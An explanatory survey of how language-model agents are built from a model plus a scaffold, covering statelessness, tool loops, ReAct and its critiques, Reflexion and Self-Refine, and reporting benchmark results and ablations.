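# Reason-act-observe loops, reflection and memory: the basic parts of a language-model agent

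## What a language model lacks on its own

A language-model agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. The task might be to fix a bug in a program or to answer a research question using the web. A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. On its own, it answers once and stops. An ordinary program, called a scaffold or harness, turns the model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, carrying out the actions in its output and adding the results to the text for the next call. Since 2022 researchers have extended scaffolds with task lists, stores of notes, written reasoning between actions, and steps in which the model criticises its own work.

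Such an agent keeps working after each answer, follows some kind of plan and, when things go well, keeps to the objective its user set. It is not obvious which of these abilities come from the model and which from the program. This section starts with a single call to the model, with no program around it.

### One call to the model

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) sets out the procedure. The whole input passes through the network once, and the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token at random according to them. The program that runs the model appends this token to the text, and the pass repeats until the answer is complete. If zᵢ is the score of token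 i, the rule for the next token is

p(next token = i | context, weights) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The probabilities a language model assigns to the next token depend only on its weights, the context and the temperature, T. The weights are the numbers that training fixed inside the network, and the context is all the text in the call so far. The temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Yesterday's conversation therefore has no influence on today's answer unless it is included in the context.

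A language model retains nothing from a call after it ends. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call this statelessness and list it among the features that distinguish language models from traditional software agents, whose internal state changes as they run. They add that the models are stochastic, so the same question can get different answers.

A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program resends the whole conversation with every message. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, tells them to do this. In its examples, the message "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens, while a request containing the greeting, the reply and a new question uses 30. Programmers can also write the earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from them. Perrier and Bennett conclude that any apparent persistence is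 an effect of how someone selects and resends earlier text, "rather than a property of the LLM itself".

Anthropic now offers a test version of a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so each request needs to include only the new messages. The company discards a conversation within an hour of its last use. The feature changes who stores the text, but the model's weights still hold no record of it.

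### Context, tools and the scaffold

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both the input and the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input, and Anthropic gives one million for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. But as the context grows, models become less accurate and recall less of what is in it, an effect that engineers call context rot.

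Much of the context comes from someone other than the user. It normally begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes once and the scaffold sends with every call. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex gives each item in the context a role that determines its priority, with system instructions highest and the model's own earlier messages lowest. Codex also inserts a description of the folders it may write to, the rules for asking permission and the current working directory before the user's request.

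The scaffold also sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. A tool call is model output that the scaffold reads as a command. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model produces a call to the tool named "shell" with the command "cat README.md", which displays the file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and then control returns to the user.

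A language model does not itself execute the tool calls it writes. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) shows this with Coderlet, a deliberately small coding agent. Its scaffold checks the name and arguments of every tool call before running it. If the model names a tool that does not exist, the scaffold changes no files and adds a rejection notice to the model's next context. The model can then correct the call, but only because the scaffold ran the model again with the notice included.

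Writers on agents define the scaffold, or harness, differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything outside the model as harness, including system prompts. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces all of this to context management, meaning that the scaffold should give the model everything useful for the task and nothing misleading at every step.

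Where theOLine between model and scaffold is drawn affects which of them a behaviour is attributed to. Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "continue until all tests pass" and the agent continues. The widest definition of the scaffold includes the system prompt, so it attributes the persistence to the scaffold, although the sentence would have had no effect on a model that ignored it. It is safer to define the scaffold as the program that builds the prompts, runs the actions and decides when to call the model again, and to attribute the effect of an instruction to the scaffold and the model together.

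### Persistence, planning and goal maintenance

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "make the failing test in this code repository pass, without editing the test file". A repository is the folder that holds a program's files, and a test is code that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result. A competent person would run the test, read the error message, find the faulty function, change it and run the test again. One call to a model cannot do this, because the model has not received the files and can only produce general advice or a guess at the fault.

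The first thing missing is persistence, which means both that activity continues after each answer and that state carries over from one call to the next. These are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A scaffold that sent the same request every minute and kept no record would stay active without carrying over any state, so it might run the failing test all night without using the results of earlier runs. A saved conversation that nobody reopens keeps its state but has no further activity.

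Computer scientists expected agents to stay active long before language models existed. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this definition partly because it "runs once and then goes into a coma", and a language model on its own fails for the same reason.

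Carried-over state has to live outside the model, because the model keeps nothing between calls. In the repository example it lives in two places. The transcript, the growing record of the run, contains the commands and their results, and the repository itself contains the half-finished repair. The two can come apart. Li points out that if a tool changes a file and the scaffold then fails to save its record, the change may remain with no record of how it came about. (Perrier and Bennett use "persistence" more strictly, for an agent that keeps the same identity across separate instances. An agent can carry a repair through to the end without meeting that standard.)

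Planning means choosing and ordering steps before taking them, and revising them afterwards. In the example, it includes reading the error message before opening any files, and changing the plan when the fault turns out to be in a different module. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model does the planning and reasoning, while the scaffold turns its outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs. *Phronix* (2026) similarly attributes capability to the model and "reliability and memory" to the loop around it. Both are background descriptions unsupported by measurements, and the division is less clear in real systems. For example, Bolin lists a tool called "update_plan" for Codex. The scaffold provides a place for the plan and the model fills it in, so the planning can't be attributed entirely to either one without further evidence.

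Goal maintenance means that later actions still serve the original objective and respect its constraints. One constraint here is the ban on editing the test file, which is often the quickest way to make the test pass. If the scaffold drops the original request to save space, the failing test still shows that the code needs fixing, but nothing in the repository records the ban. A programmer could make the test file read-only, which would enforce the ban whatever the model produced, but would not show whether the model would have respected it.

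### Why the source of these abilities matters

If a short program can supply persistence, planning and goal maintenance, anyone with access to a model that only answers questions can turn it into an agent by writing that program. Judging the model's risks by how passive it looks is therefore unsafe. Macedo's definition requires no further training of the model, no second model and no user interface. On this view, releasing a capable model also means releasing a potential agent, whatever product its developer had in mind.

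If training supplies abilities such as planning and goal maintenance, a loop around a model that lacks them will only produce a long series of useless steps. Evaluators should then look for these abilities in the model and expect them to change with each new version. The answer also affects where controls belong, because limits on the number of calls or on writable files are part of the scaffold, and somebody with their own copy of the model can leave them out.

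*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as a system that organises five operations around an objective: perception, state maintenance, reasoning and decision-making, action, and adaptation to feedback. These operations may well have different sources. A short program can store text and run commands, but it is much less clear that it can make the decisions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", which leaves open what the loop contributes.

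Perrier and Bennett would object to calling a language model in a loop an agent in the normal sense, because they think a scaffold leaves the underlying model stateless, random and sensitive to small changes in wording. This is a fair warning about reliability, since a slight rewording of the context could alter what the system pursues. But the system can still do harm, such as by editing the wrong file, whether or not it meets a philosophical standard of agency.

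### Three tests

Researchers most often find out what a component does by removing it and running the system again, which they call an ablation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues did this in *ReAct* (2022), which introduced alternating written reasoning with actions, by deleting either the reasoning or the actions from the examples in their prompts. If success falls, the component was contributing something for that model on those tasks, but it may not have supplied the function alone. For example, the repository agent would show no planning beyond its first answer without the loop, but this would not prove that the loop does the planning. An unchanged result is also ambiguous, because another component may have taken over the work. Macedo also removes his four elements one at a time, but only in argument. He establishes that a system without a loop "answers once and stops", but not how much each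 element adds in practice.

A subtler test is to replace the component with something simpler. An experimenter could replace a task list that the model writes with a fixed one ("run the test, read the error, edit, run again"), or a searchable database with a plain text file. If the agent does just as well, it didn't need the more sophisticated version, though it may still need the function, since a plain text file is also a memory. Elaborate components often make extra calls to the model, which alone may explain any advantage they show, so the comparison should allow the simple replacement the same number of calls.

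The last test is to stop the agent halfway and give its transcript, plan or notes to another model. This is easy to do, because a model continues from whatever history it receives. If the second model finishes the repair, the necessary state was in the text. If a stronger model succeeds from notes with which a weaker one had stalled, the difference is in the weights. But a good model might have made the repair without any notes, because the failing test is still in the repository, so the experimenter needs a comparison run that starts from the same files and an empty record. A failure may mean that the notes were incomplete or that the second model could not use them. Some transcripts are also not fully readable by another company's model. Bolin explains that Codex's record includes encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so another company's model would have to work without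 that part.

### Work before October 2022

Most of the pieces of an agent existed separately before Yao and colleagues published ReAct in October 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published earlier that year, had a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, and it helped with arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The model took no actions, so it could not check its facts against the outside world, and Yao and colleagues describe how mistakes spread through the later steps. WebGPT (2021) could act by using the internet to answer questions, which it learned to do through imitation and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In SayCan (2022) and related work, a language model generated actions or plans for an interactive environment, and a separate controller chose among them or executed them. Inner Monologue (2022) came closest to combining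 reasoning and acting, with a limited form of verbal reasoning that restated where things were while the system handled a few blocks. Yao and colleagues knew of no study that had combined the two for tasks in general, or tested whether the combination did better than either alone.

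## Alternating reasoning with actions (from 2022)

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets a language model write out its reasoning between commands. Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google tested it mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights. In most of their experiments, they did not train the model and changed only the text it received and the program that ran its commands.

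### Thoughts as a kind of action

Their formal description starts from an ordinary agent, whose context at step t is the sequence of its observations and actions so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each observation o is text that the environment returns, such as the contents of a file. Each action a comes from the set A of commands that the environment accepts. The language model is the policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action aₜ in a given context cₜ.

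ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, so the model may now produce any piece of text as well as any command. Yao and colleagues call a piece of text from L a thought. A thought does nothing to the environment and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought can therefore influence later behaviour only through the context.

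The model can use a thought to break the goal into parts, pick out the useful sentence in a long observation, note which part of the task it has finished, or change its plan after a command fails. In a household game, it may also draw on common knowledge about where people keep lettuce. The prompts for that game treat a thought as a command beginning with "think:", and the reply is always "OK.", which adds no new information.

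The space L is unlimited, so an agent could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues relied instead on what PaLM had already learned from text, and put between one and six solved tasks in the prompt as examples. People made these examples by solving a task and typing their thoughts above their actions. The examples for question answering alternate strictly between thoughts and actions. Those for tasks with dozens of actions contain only occasional thoughts, and the model determines where to put its own.

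### The loop

A scaffold for ReAct needs only a few lines:

```
context = instructions + solved examples + task
repeat at most max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output is only a thought:
        continue                        # nothing happens outside
    action = read_command(output)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer                   # the model ends the run
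    if the environment accepts action:
        observation = run(action)
    else:
        observation = "Nothing happens."
    context = context + observation
return no answer                        # the step limit ends the run
```

The run stops when the model issues a finish command or reaches the step limit. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not improve the results. DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, includes a version of ReAct. Its documentation gives a default limit of five cycles, after which the program returns an empty string if the model has not finished.

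In this loop, output without a command leads to another call, whereas in Codex it ends the turn, so a model that wrote only "next I should run the tests" would get to continue here but not in Codex.

In the repository example, the agent must make a failing test pass without editing the test file. On the first turn, the context holds little more than the request. The model writes that it needs to see the error and issues a command to run the test. The scaffold runs the command and appends the result, which shows that the function parse_date rejected 29 February 2024.

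On the second turn the model receives the request, its own first thought and command, and the error message. It writes that the function probably mishandles leap years, that the test file is off limits, and that it should look at the function. Its command displays dates.py, and the scaffold appends the code. On the third turn the model writes that the leap-year condition is reversed and that it should correct the condition and then rerun the test. It issues the edit, and the scaffold reports that the file has been saved.

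The fourth turn would begin with all of this in the context, including the intention to rerun the test. That intention, the knowledge of leap years and the reminder about the test file all came from the model, not from the scaffold's code. A different model might have left out the reminder.

### Answering questions with Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues first tried ReAct on two sets of problems. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. FEVER contains claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The model received only the question or claim, without any passages, and could use three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page did not exist. Another returned the page's next sentence containing a given phrase, and the last submitted an answer.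 Yao and colleagues deliberately made these commands weaker than the search systems of the time so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

The prompts for acting alone and reasoning alone were cut-down versions of the same solved examples, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. Yao and colleagues also sampled 21 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common answer. They combined this vote with ReAct in two ways. One used the vote when ReAct ran out of steps, and the other used ReAct when no answer won half of the votes.

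| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of reasoning | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points in both columns. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a prompt that asked for the answer straight away. PaLM could already answer many of the questions without searching, and a weak search tool could lead it to wrong answers. The combinations did best because they used both what the model had learned in training and what it could look up. Systems trained specifically for the tasks scored far higher than all of these, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

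Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand to see why the methods failed in different ways. They read 50 runs with correct answers and 50 with incorrect answers from each of ReAct and reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Among correct answers, 14% of those from reasoning alone relied on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's.

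Faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without acting. Unhelpful search results caused another 23% of ReAct's failures, and most of the rest were correct answers worded differently from the official one. In one kind of faulty reasoning, which occurred only with ReAct, the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their decoding method, which always chose the most probable next token. The loop may make the problem worse, because it adds each repetition to the context and so gives the model a longer pattern to continue.

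When given only examples in the prompt, the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion weights, did worse with ReAct than with any of the other three basic prompts. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. The loop was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the improvement came from the change in weights.

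### Household tasks and shopping

The gains were larger on longer tasks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a countertop. A game may have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues annotated three solved games for each of six kinds of task. Each prompt contained two of the three games, and using every pair in both orders gave six prompts for each kind. The prompts for acting without reasoning used the same games with the thoughts removed.

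ReAct solved 71% of 134 new games with its best set of prompts, compared with 45% for the best set that had actions but no thoughts. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games for each kind of task, solved 37%. ReAct averaged 57% across its sets of prompts and solved 48% with the worst, so changing which solved games were in the prompt, or their order, could matter almost as much as adding thoughts.

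One pair of runs shows the difference. When the model only took actions, it found the knife and tried to clean it at a countertop, with no sink in reach. The game reported that nothing happened, and the model kept repeating the same commands in the same few places until the run ended. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, it noted after picking up the knife that it next had to go to the sink, and went there.

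Yao and colleagues also tested whether any running commentary would work as well. They rewrote the thoughts in the examples in the style of Inner Monologue, the earlier robotics system, to state only the goal and the current part of the task. The new thoughts did not mark when a part was complete, work out the next one, or suggest where an object might be. Success with the best prompts fell from 71% to 53%, although this version did better on cleaning tasks (68% against 58%). In the knife game, the model wrote that it had to find "a clean knife", but it picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop, and then repeatedly tried to put the knife there again.

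In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the agent had to buy a product that met a written request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40% of 500 cases, compared with 30.1% for an agent that acted without reasoning. Agents trained on human demonstrations succeeded in about 29% of cases, and human experts in 59.6%.

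*ReAct Prompting*, the project's code page, gives results for a second model, OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 beat PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) and narrowly on HotpotQA, but did worse on FEVER (54% against 62.2%) and WebShop (35.8% against 40%).

### The challenge to ReAct

Whenever the experiments changed the thoughts in the prompt, they also changed the examples, so the examples could also explain the results. In May 2024, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct succeeded because the solved examples closely resembled the test tasks. In the original prompts, a model that had to heat an apple had just seen two solved heating tasks. On this account, the model was copying the examples' pattern and changing the names, and the thoughts contributed little.

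They tested newer models on ALFWorld and changed one feature of the examples at a time. They moved all the thoughts into one block at the start to test whether thoughts need to alternate with actions. They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, to test whether the content matters. In other versions, they added failed commands to the examples, replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms, or took one or both examples from a different kind of task. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

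| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
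| Both examples from another kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for their view, since every model's success rate fell to almost zero. The lack of a command list in the prompt may explain part of the drop, because a model whose examples never heat anything has not seen how to word a heating command. But it does not explain all of it. When GPT-3.5-Instruct had examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the second object required no new command. When it had heating examples and only had to put something down, which is one part of a heating task, its success rate fell from 18% to zero.

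The evidence on thoughts is more mixed. Moving them to the start helped all three OpenAI models, which is evidence against the claim that thoughts must alternate with actions. It does not show that planning is useless, because the block at the start is a plan. Moving the thoughts was possible only because the simulated house doesn't change until the agent acts, a condition that Verma and colleagues state in their later revision. In the repository example, nobody could have written the thought about leap years before the test ran.

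The placebo hardly affected GPT-3.5-Turbo and seemed to help GPT-4, but it cut Claude Opus's success rate almost in half. Verma and colleagues ran only 60 games each for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, so a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Claude's drop of more than 26 points is too large to dismiss as sampling error. At least one of the four models was apparently using the content of the thoughts, or what the examples taught it to write.

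Models also often failed to act on their thoughts. The game rejected the command that followed a thought 40% of the time with GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a revised version of the paper, added a comparison missing from the first version by running the models with the thoughts deleted, as Yao and colleagues had done. A later release of GPT-4 won 70% of games by acting alone and only 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus did better with them. Bhambri and colleagues also tested the models on WebShop, where none scored above single digits with any prompt. They used their own sample of shopping requests and attribute the drop from the original 40% to a weaker match between the examples and the requests. Because the scores were so close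 to zero, they provide little evidence about the value of thoughts.

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result on the same game. All four models did better with ReAct's thoughts than without. GPT-4o rose from 76.1% to 85.1%, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights from 53.7% to 81.3%, and the smaller Llama, with 8 billion, from 21.6% to 29.1%. Yet Bhambri and colleagues had recorded zero for both GPT-4o and the smaller Llama under every prompt. GPT-4o kept putting explanations in front of its commands, which the scaffold used by Bhambri and colleagues did not accept. They chose not to write a more tolerant parser for one model. This kept the comparison between models fair, but the score then depended on following the format as well as on the ability to carry out the task. The same problem may have lowered some of their other ReAct scores, though this is unclear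 from their results.

Kim and colleagues also measured how thoughts affect the next action. In one game the agent had to heat an apple and throw it away, and it had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, the smaller Llama gave heating a high probability but also gave other commands a noticeable share. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable commands. When they inserted a false or conflicting thought, probability shifted towards wrong commands.

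Across 134 games they calculated the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible actions:

H = −Σₐ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

The average fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from between three and four equally likely actions to little more than one. Thoughts therefore affect actions. But a confident choice can still be wrong, and even GPT-4o lost some games with thoughts that it won without them. So Verma and colleagues have a strong case about the examples but a weaker one about the thoughts.

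### Models that need no examples

Their main finding concerns examples in the prompt, but many current agents work without any. Developers now train models to use tools, and the scaffold supplies a description of each tool, so the prompt doesn't need to contain a solved task. The collapse in the last row of the table therefore has no direct equivalent in these agents. A model's performance could still depend in a similar way on how closely a task resembles those in its training, but experiments that vary the prompt can't detect that.

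The loop has changed little. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), it now often runs with reasoning models, which are trained to produce intermediate reasoning before they answer and do so at every step before calling any tools. Training now produces the thoughts that Yao and colleagues obtained with handwritten examples.

Researchers do not yet know whether the content of the thoughts matters. A new way to study this is to delete the reasoning from earlier turns but keep the commands and results. This tests whether the agent needs its old thoughts. It does not test whether reasoning before acting helps, because the model can still reason afresh at each turn.

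Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept it within the current turn. They tested eight openly available models on conversations of two to eight turns that required tools, and ran every condition three times. Deletion lowered one model's success rate by 51.3 percentage points and raised another's by 3.9, and model size did not predict the effect. They also note that OpenAI recommends carrying reasoning forward, while DeepSeek advises discarding it.

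Results vary in other studies too. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning adds about 2 to 5% on conversations of the same kind. *DeepTool* (2026) found a benefit on all seven of its benchmarks. In *ReCAP* (2025), removing the written reasoning sharply reduced success on a simulated cooking task that took about 40 rounds on average. The Chinese company MiniMax designed its M2 models to keep their reasoning from turn to turn, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains, especially in web research and software engineering. A model trained this way probably does badly without its old reasoning partly because its training rarely included contexts where that reasoning was missing.

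*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a test on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Deleting all past reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut the input from 3.0 million tokens to 1.1 million, though most of the improvement came from one of the four kinds of task. Small changes to old reasoning could also make a run proceed quite differently. Deleting a random 10% of it reduced the input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. A single comparison of this kind is therefore weak evidence, and the results from Li and colleagues deserve more weight because they ran each condition three times.

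### What the loop supplies

The acting-only runs used the same loop as ReAct, so they show what the loop provides without written thoughts. The scaffold called the model again after every command, and the transcript carried the results into the next call. In the knife game, the agent therefore kept acting until the end and had a full record of its failed attempts, but still made no progress.

The agent's plan was in its thoughts, which the model wrote and the loop only stored. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this by editing a failed ALFWorld run. After they removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, the agent completed the task with the same weights, scaffold and commands. A person could thus correct the agent by editing two thoughts instead of typing out dozens of actions. The deletion experiments qualify this for newer models, some of which can evidently reconstruct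 a plan from the commands and results when the old thoughts are gone.

Keeping the goal in the transcript does not ensure that the agent follows it. In the run that ended with a dirty knife on the countertop, the request for a clean one was in the context throughout, but the model had restated the task as finding a clean knife instead of cleaning one. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by instructing the model to describe its situation in relation to the goal before each action, and by giving it a matching example. ReAct instead asks the model to reason about the next step. GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 85.1% with ReAct to 93.3% with the new instructions, and the smaller Llama's rose from 29.1% to 60.5%. The loop was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the instructions and from what the model wrote in response to them.

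The loop's state also lasts for only one run. When an agent reaches its step limit, the scaffold returns no answer, and a new attempt starts from the original prompt with no record of the failure. The agent can then repeat the same mistake. Reflexion addressed this problem in 2023 by having the model write a criticism of each failed attempt for use in the next.

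## Having the model criticise its own work (from 2023)

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a slower loop around the reason-act-observe loop. When the agent fails a task, the model writes a criticism of its attempt, and the scaffold restarts the task with that criticism in the context. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning because the agent improves by trial and error while its weights stay the same.

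### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three parts and a memory. The actor is a language model that attempts the task, for example with ReAct. The evaluator scores the finished attempt, and may be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model. The self-reflection model receives the transcript, the score and the earlier notes, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. It can be the same language model as the actor with a different prompt.

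If τₜ is the transcript of attempt t, the evaluator Mₑ gives it the score rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), and the self-reflection model writes the note

srₜ = M_sr(τₜ, rₜ, memory)

The whole procedure is again only a few lines of ordinary code:

```
memory = []
repeat at most max_trials times:
    transcript = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(transcript)
    if score is a pass:
        return transcript
    note = reflect(task, transcript, score, memory)
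    memory = the last 1 to 3 notes, including this one
    reset the environment
```

The score may show only that the attempt failed, so the self-reflection model has to work out which of perhaps 30 actions caused the failure. Shinn and colleagues kept only the last three notes for household games and questions, and the last one for programming, to stay within the context window.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt it found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2, wrongly wrote that it had found a lamp there, and twice tried to switch it on. In its note after this attempt, the agent recommended finding the lamp before the mug and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

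The note's diagnosis was wrong, because the successful attempt also picked up the mug first. The note helped because it recorded where the lamp was. Evidently, the facts in a note can be useful even when its explanation of the failure is mistaken.

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt is failing, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule to the scaffold to detect failure. The rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

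### Revising a single output

In the same month, March 2023, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a method that improves one piece of text and never restarts a task. A single model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, using a different prompt for each step. The revision prompt contains the request x and every earlier draft y and criticism fb:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

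The cycle ends when the model judges the draft good enough or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. It then criticised the program as slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and used it in the next draft. The procedure did not run either program, so all the feedback came from the model.

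Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but some of these gains look larger than they are. For dialogue with GPT-4, they reported a rise from 25.4% to 74.6%. The first figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons won by the first draft and the second is the share won by the revision, so two equally good versions would each have scored 50%.

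Making the criticism generic or removing it lowered the model's scores, more on some tasks than on others. When rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, the model scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism, and 0 when it revised repeatedly without criticism. For speeding up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

Mathematics scores hardly improved, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, since a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) likewise found that the models could correct an error once given its location.

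### Reflexion's results

Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-3 on the same 134 ALFWorld games as Yao and colleagues. With Reflexion, it solved 130 of them (97%) over 12 rounds of attempts, about 22 percentage points more than with ReAct alone. The ReAct agent also restarted after failures, but without notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. A game counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the result is not comparable with the 71% that ReAct reached in a single attempt.

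The other results were mixed. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems, and each score is the percentage of problems for which the submitted program was correct. All rows use GPT-4 except the last, which uses StarChat-beta, a weaker open model.

| Test | Without Reflexion (%) | With Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
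| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, with ReAct | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python (StarChat-beta) | 26 | 26 |

For the programming problems, the model wrote up to six of its own tests, ran its program against them, and submitted the program once they all passed. Shinn and colleagues blame weak tests for the loss on MBPP in Python. On that benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

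This explains why Reflexion did not raise the score, but not why it lowered it. An agent that submits a wrong program too early does no worse than one that never reviews its work. To score below the baseline, the agent has to break correct programs, and another of their measurements fits that better. Failing the model's tests prompted a rewrite, but the programs that failed on MBPP were in fact correct 59% of the time, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

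Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. They concluded that the method struggles when a task requires varied exploration. They also concluded that useful self-criticism appears only in stronger models, because StarChat-beta's score did not change. StarChat-beta ran in the same loop as GPT-4, so the extra calls and stored notes were not enough by themselves.

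### Removing the tests or the reflection

Reflexion's programming agent combines two new parts, tests and written criticism. Shinn and colleagues studied the two separately on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Model writes and runs tests | Model writes a reflection | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |

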